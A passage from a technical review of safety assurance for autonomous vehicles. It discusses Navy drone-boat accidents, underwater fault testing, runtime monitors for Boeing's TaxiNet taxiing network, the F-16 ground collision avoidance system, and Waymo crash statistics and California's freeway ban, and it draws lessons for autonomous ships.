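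Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A software lock was meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock mistakenly removed the lock with a remote message. In autonomous mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres from every other object. It sped away while still tied to the towboat, then swerved from side to side in front of it. The captain had no way to take control.

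A rule to keep 80 metres away is a sensible safeguard on open water, but a boat on a short tow rope cannot follow it. The rule probably made the boat pull harder the longer the rope held. The software was not suitable for use under tow, and the lock was the only barrier against using it then. A sensor on the towing point could have been a second barrier, and a stop control on the towboat a third. The Navy's partners later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently.

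The third accident occurred the following month, during a Navy test off California. One uncrewed boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and its report appeared in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The footage shows the moving boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

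A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both California accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat builders declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it too late, or never received a command to avoid it. In any of these cases, an independent sensor that could cut the engine directly might have helped if it could detect a low boat among waves.

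The published explanations for the three accidents concern commands, operating modes, communication between programs and the lack of a look-out. Monitors for unfamiliar images and proofs about neural networks would probably not have prevented the collision on Lake Erie or the capsizing in the harbour. It is unclear how much these boats depended on learned components, so the accidents are not evidence that such components are safer than other parts.

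### What the tests measure

Stojcsics and colleagues tested each of 20 faults in the same number of missions, so the failure rate of 6 in 60 would apply at sea only if every fault were equally common there. The vehicle would do better than in the tests if weed on the propeller causes nearly all real damage and that damage is usually mild, but worse if nets often catch both rear thrusters. The developers could collect repair records from similar vehicles and weight the results by how common each fault is.

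Trial results also depend on what counts as success. Surfacing as soon as a vehicle detects severe damage may be the safest response, but in this test it would have counted as a failed mission. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a simulated inspection mission with requirements such as docking safely and keeping a distance from the equipment under inspection. It also notes that a wind farm's owner cares mainly about the cables and turbines, while the inspection company also worries about its vehicle. The person at risk on Lake Erie belonged to neither group. Baker and Balfour point out that removing the crew shifts attention to people outside the vessel, whose safety receives less scrutiny in crewed operations.

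Most of the underwater results come from simulators, including the proofs about obstacle avoidance, Ruchkin and colleagues' combined confidence monitors and the pipeline mission in *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. A simulated thruster can drop to exactly 66.5% efficiency in one second and stay there, whereas a real propeller may pick up weed gradually, shed some of it and vibrate, which could produce readings the detector has never received. Baker and Balfour recommend using simulation to establish how a vessel normally behaves and to decide which trials are worth running, but they argue that its results are not conclusive.

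Few teams test their safeguards on the same task, so their results are hard to compare. *SUAVE* (2023) offers a reusable simulation in which an underwater vehicle must find a pipeline and then follow it. The vehicle's thrusters can fail, and the visibility changes. In clear water the vehicle can search from higher up and cover more seabed, but in murky water it must descend and may take longer. Different teams can test their own methods for adapting to these changes on this shared task. The task leaves out launching, recovery and contact with people, though the capsizing in California happened while boats were being towed out of a harbour.

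Competitions allow comparisons in real water. *Advancing Accessible Underwater Robotics* (2026) describes RAMI 2025 in La Spezia, Italy, where underwater vehicles had to find a damaged pipe and close a valve. The competition area was 50 by 25 metres and 4 to 6 metres deep, with visibility of 1 to 3 metres. These conditions test how vehicles perform in murky water better than simulated images do. But a team's result reflects its whole vehicle, so a vehicle with a good monitor and a weak gripper could still do badly. Organizers could learn more about the safeguards by having each team repeat a run with its monitor switched off, or by disabling a thruster without telling the team which one.

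Researchers also tend to test one safeguard at a time, although safeguards can interfere with each other. Vanderbilt's vehicle has half its horizontal thrust after severe damage. If the program that triggers the emergency brake is still set for four working thrusters, it may brake too late. Mission time and distance from the path would not reveal this unless an obstacle were in the way.

Combined tests need not take long. Testing the 20 thruster faults with five levels of visibility and six arrangements of obstacles, three times per combination, would require 1,800 runs. At 150 seconds per run, these would take 75 hours on one computer in real time. Developers could then repeat the worst cases in a tank or a sheltered harbour, where deliberately weakening a thruster puts only the vehicle at risk.

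## The same methods on aircraft, ground vehicles and cars

Teams in DARPA's programme also tried their tools on a taxiing aircraft and an army vehicle. Fighter jets and driverless cars were not part of the programme, but they have a record from years of ordinary use, which autonomous vessels mostly lack.

### Steering along a painted line

Boeing's task for the programme was the camera-guided taxiing on which Asaadi and colleagues tested their Bayesian network. From each image, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

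In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to search for failures. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images the network had learned from, so they could not target known gaps in its training. In a flight simulator, they varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading, up to 8 metres from the runway centreline and 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

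The aircraft managed this in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9%. The network did badly in dim early-morning light. The aircraft veered off completely where another runway crossed the first and hid its markings. Results were erratic on clear afternoons, and the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image after noon. The erratic results disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

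They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft then passed every time, so the network, not the controller, had caused all the failures. The same check would suit the pipeline vehicle, because if it still lost the pipe with perfect perception, better sonar images would not help.

The researchers then trained new networks on simulated images, using training sets of the same size as Boeing's.

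| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

These figures allow a comparison between networks, but they do not predict failures in ordinary taxiing, which rarely begins 8 metres off the line. The last network still tended to stray several metres at the intersection, and on the rest of the runway it did worse than the two networks before it.

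Training on extra images of a known failure can make a network worse. When Fremont and colleagues trained the second network further on added images of the intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Adding the same number of images of general conditions instead raised it to 85%. A ferry developer who adds hundreds of pictures of kayaks after the system misses one should therefore repeat all the earlier tests, not just the one that failed.

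### Measuring the same distance in three other ways

Even after better training, the aircraft broke the rule in one run out of seven, so it also needed protection during operation. Collins Aerospace built this protection with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why ordinary aviation methods were not enough for neural networks. The software standard DO-178C calls for evidence that a program meets its requirements and has no unintended functions. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that the tests run all of it. In a neural network, no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a few images may run all the code without revealing that the network responds badly to shadows.

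The team therefore accepted that the network might contain surprises and used a form of the Simplex architecture to limit their effects. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time. This is the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error, and it also corrects the GPS position.
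- The inertial monitor adds up the measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate. It serves when the other two are unavailable.

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. As an example with invented error sizes, a constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the measured velocity makes the position wrong by 2 metres after 40 seconds. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration makes the position wrong by ½ × 0.01 × *t*², which reaches 2 metres after 20 seconds. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap but not a long taxi.

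A program called the contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to command the aircraft to keep its normal speed, slow down or halt. It bases the command on the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids needless stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, and the aircraft uses the result to decide when it can resume after slowing or halting.

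The team used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the program that selects a monitor, along with proofs that both programs are correct. The proofs cover the decisions these programs make from the estimates, but not the estimates themselves.

The team created faults by deliberately training networks badly. One network was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the safeguard can work, but Cofer gives no failure rates.

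The faults also favored the safeguard, because the network's poor training for afternoon light does not affect GPS. Low sun without GPS would be a harder test, since glare could impair the network and the vision monitor at the same time.

Cofer justifies using a neural network on an aircraft that has three other ways to find the centreline by saying that the network provides accuracy and performance, while the monitors only have to establish that the aircraft is within its limits. That works for taxiing, but many learned components have no such substitute. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For a ferry's kayak detector they may not be able to, because no other instrument on board measures the kayaks' positions as directly as GPS measures the ferry's.

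Asaadi and colleagues tested their own monitor, the Bayesian network described earlier, on the same task. In a test just before noon under a clear sky, the neural network's estimates revealed only 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the line. The Bayesian network detected 80% of them and wrongly rejected 2% of the safe cases.

The teams also tested their tools on the small real aircraft that stopped when its camera was obscured. When an obstacle lay ahead, the aircraft went around it. The difference makes sense, because an aircraft needs a usable view to steer around something. DARPA did not publish the number of runs.

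### Avoiding other aircraft, and the problem of certification

The Collins team next worked on avoiding another aircraft in flight. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. A separate program predicts both routes and the other aircraft's path, then chooses a route that keeps the two aircraft far enough apart. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes tests with a moving storm cell and with a deliberately defective network.

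The researchers also analysed Boeing's avoidance network with Marabou, a verification tool. As they expected, the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Developers can correct this specific fault, while the backup planner also protects against faults that nobody has found.

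Ships also broadcast their positions, through the automatic identification system (AIS), so a ship could compare two planned routes in the same way. But a kayak normally carries no transmitter, so to detect one the program would depend on the same cameras or radar as the planners.

Cofer argues that regulators could accept small networks with a few numerical inputs even for the most critical functions, if developers can rule out unintended behaviour. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, they could accept a network as a black box after ordinary tests. Under this scheme, regulators still could not accept vision networks such as TaxiNet for critical functions. The industry standard for machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Kirov (2026) gave the talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

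Boeing has continued with taxiing, and in 2025 it tested a system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA airfield in California. According to NASA, the aircraft followed digital instructions to the runway without additional input from the pilots. Boeing (2025) compares the system to an autopilot, which pilots monitor constantly. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing also worked with the European aviation regulator to establish what rules such systems should meet. Because pilots were on board to take over, these tests provide little evidence about how an aircraft would taxi without them.

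### Separating ground from obstacles

HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. The vehicle had to follow a planned path and drive around obstacles, using a lidar that measured the distance to thousands of points around it. A learned classifier labelled each point as ground or non-ground, and the vehicle treated groups of non-ground points as obstacles.

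These two labels are easier to define than "pipeline" or "kayak". To take an invented example, an engineer could require that the classifier never label a point as ground if it lies more than 30 centimetres above the surrounding surface. A program can check this rule without a definition of a rock or a tree. But the rule would treat tall grass as an obstacle and miss ditches, which lie below the surface.

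DARPA reported that HRL's classifier satisfied mathematical correctness properties and did significantly better than a baseline system. DARPA gave no figures and did not list the properties, so readers cannot tell whether the proof covered the errors that matter most, such as labelling a rock as ground.

HRL also built mathematical models of the learned components, with computer-checked proofs of safety. Its tools computed the circumstances in which a component could cause harm, and the researchers simulated those cases to confirm that they were unsafe. During the drive, a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the model.

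Ruchkin and colleagues' model monitor for the underwater vehicle has the same purpose, so the idea already works in more than one domain. The ground classifier would need more changes for use at sea because water has no fixed surface, a wave can rise higher than a swimmer's head, and calm water reflects little of a lidar's light back to the sensor.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

The automatic ground collision avoidance system protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness or orientation and are about to hit the ground. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014. Its only escape maneuver is to roll the wings level and pull up hard. The system continually predicts the path this maneuver would take from the aircraft's present position and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control until the danger has passed.

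A simplified calculation shows when it must act. An aircraft that dives at speed *V* and angle *γ*, and needs *t* seconds to react and level its wings, loses about this much height:

*H* = *Vt* sin *γ* + *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

*g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. At 200 metres per second, with *t* = 1 second and *n* = 5, the aircraft loses about 240 metres in a 30-degree dive and 680 metres in a 60-degree dive. The system waits until the escape is almost too late, as a good Simplex decision module should. A fixed minimum height of 680 metres would also be safe in both cases, but it would prevent pilots from flying low on purpose.

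The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, which is strong evidence that it is useful. This count is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out needless interventions and crashes that the system did not prevent.

The system's task is much narrower than navigation. The ground does not move or react, a map shows where it is, and engineers know well how the aircraft responds to its controls. The system predicts only seconds ahead, and there is nearly always free air above. It does not have to recognize anything in an image or decide who should give way. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety filter that prevents collisions with other aircraft and keeps the aircraft out of forbidden areas.

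A ship could use a similar system to avoid running aground. Every few seconds, a program would predict the ship's path in its tightest safe turn and under its hardest braking, and compare both paths with the charted depths. It would intervene when only one of the two paths still stayed in deep enough water. The program would have to add the tide to the charted depth and allow for errors in old surveys. It would also have to act much earlier than a fighter's system does, because a ship needs a lot of room to turn or stop. It could not replace collision avoidance, because another vessel could be in the way of the turn.

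### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

A driverless car's counterpart to a fallback state is the minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, normally a standstill, that the car enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a heavy truck may have to enter a minimal risk condition if the police divert it onto a road outside its operational design domain.

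The *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the stated domain. For vehicles other than heavy trucks, the DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires at least 50,000 miles of tests on public roads throughout that domain. The DMV announced its new rules in April 2026.

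By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about one in 17,000 miles, and human drivers have injury crashes far less often than that. Waymo, which runs the largest body of driverless trips with published safety data, covered more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That works out to about 1,026 crashes for human drivers, or one every 263,000 miles, and about 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles. The required tests can therefore reveal gross faults, but they cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

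Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Chance matters more when there are so few crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

This is the company's own analysis, but independent evidence supports the direction of its findings. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and counted only crashes that a driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes, or about one every 780,000 miles.

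On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. After the November ban, Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company had halted freeway trips in California once before that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

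The ban is consistent with the crash figures. An earlier version of Waymo's data page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so an 82% reduction there is little evidence of safety on freeways. Crash counts also exclude cases where a car drives past road workers without hitting anyone. And the average over 270 million miles can be excellent even if the cars handle one rare situation badly every time. The three cars in the same closure probably made related mistakes, because the cars in a fleet run much the same software.

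The minimal risk condition could not help until a car detected that it was outside its operating domain. A certificate that a car cannot operate outside that domain depends on the same detection. Even after detecting this, a car that stops in a work zone may block the workers' vehicles, and one that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash behind it.

A warning from outside the vehicle avoids some of these problems. Under California's new rules, emergency officials can send an electronic request to keep a company's cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 3.5 kilometres in that time, so the request may come too late for cars already close, but a ship at 5 metres per second covers only 600 metres. Harbour authorities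 could therefore use similar messages to keep autonomous ships away from divers or a regatta, although a ship without a working link would still need to detect them itself.

### What developers did in practice

Most of these methods come from research projects. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build autonomous systems about what they do in practice, but the responses date from April to June 2019. Of the 110 respondents with relevant experience, 38 gave details of 58 autonomous components.

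Developers used machine learning for only 12% of the 58 components, or about seven. Explicit rules were much more common, at 35%, followed by planning methods at 22% and statistical methods at 18%. Only 3% used learning that continued during operation. Of the respondents who rated how serious a failure could be, 45% said it could be hazardous or catastrophic. Developers specified the requirements for 31 of the components in the same way as for ordinary software.

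In 2019, then, the typical autonomous component was a conventional program that engineers could still test and verify with established methods. Machine learning has spread since then, so the survey is a poor guide to the present, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating it. The survey is also a poor guide to driverless cars. About 40% of respondents worked in the space industry and only 9% in the car industry, perhaps because car makers do not let their engineers discuss their work.

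### How the domains compare with ships

| | Taxiing aircraft | Fighter near the ground | Driverless car | Surface ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | About 2 seconds from the 2-metre limit to the runway's edge | Seconds | Seconds | Often tens of seconds or minutes |
| Safe stop | Usually possible, but it blocks the runway | None, so it must climb | Good at a kerb, poor in a freeway lane | Needs room, and the ship then drifts |
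| Communication | Radio to the control tower, pilots on board in tests | Not needed for the escape | Mobile network | Radio or satellite, sometimes slow or lost |
| Rules | Controllers' instructions and painted lines | Stay above the terrain | Traffic law, lanes and signs | COLREGs and good seamanship |
| Data | Repeated runs on mapped runways | Terrain maps | Hundreds of millions of miles | Few vessels and few recorded near-collisions |

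The Collins architecture would suit a ferry on a fixed route, where the monitors would have more time for each check. Separate monitors could use satellite positioning, radar distances to the quays and an inertial sensor to check whether the ferry is on course, and the command to slow would be as useful as on a runway. An underwater vehicle would lose the preferred monitor because it can't receive the satellite signal, so the contingency manager would have to slow the vehicle or abandon the mission sooner.

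Falsification and retraining also carry over, but only for failures the simulator can reproduce. The flight simulator could render the shadow that confused TaxiNet, but tests in a sonar simulator that omits surface echoes could not show that a network mistakes those echoes for a pipe.

The statistical evidence behind Waymo's figures will be hard to match at sea. Suppose conventional ships of some type have one serious collision every 50 ship-years (an invented figure). By the 3/*n* rule, autonomous ships would need about 150 ship-years without a serious collision to show that they are no worse. Ten ships would take 15 years to accumulate that record, with no major software update during that time.
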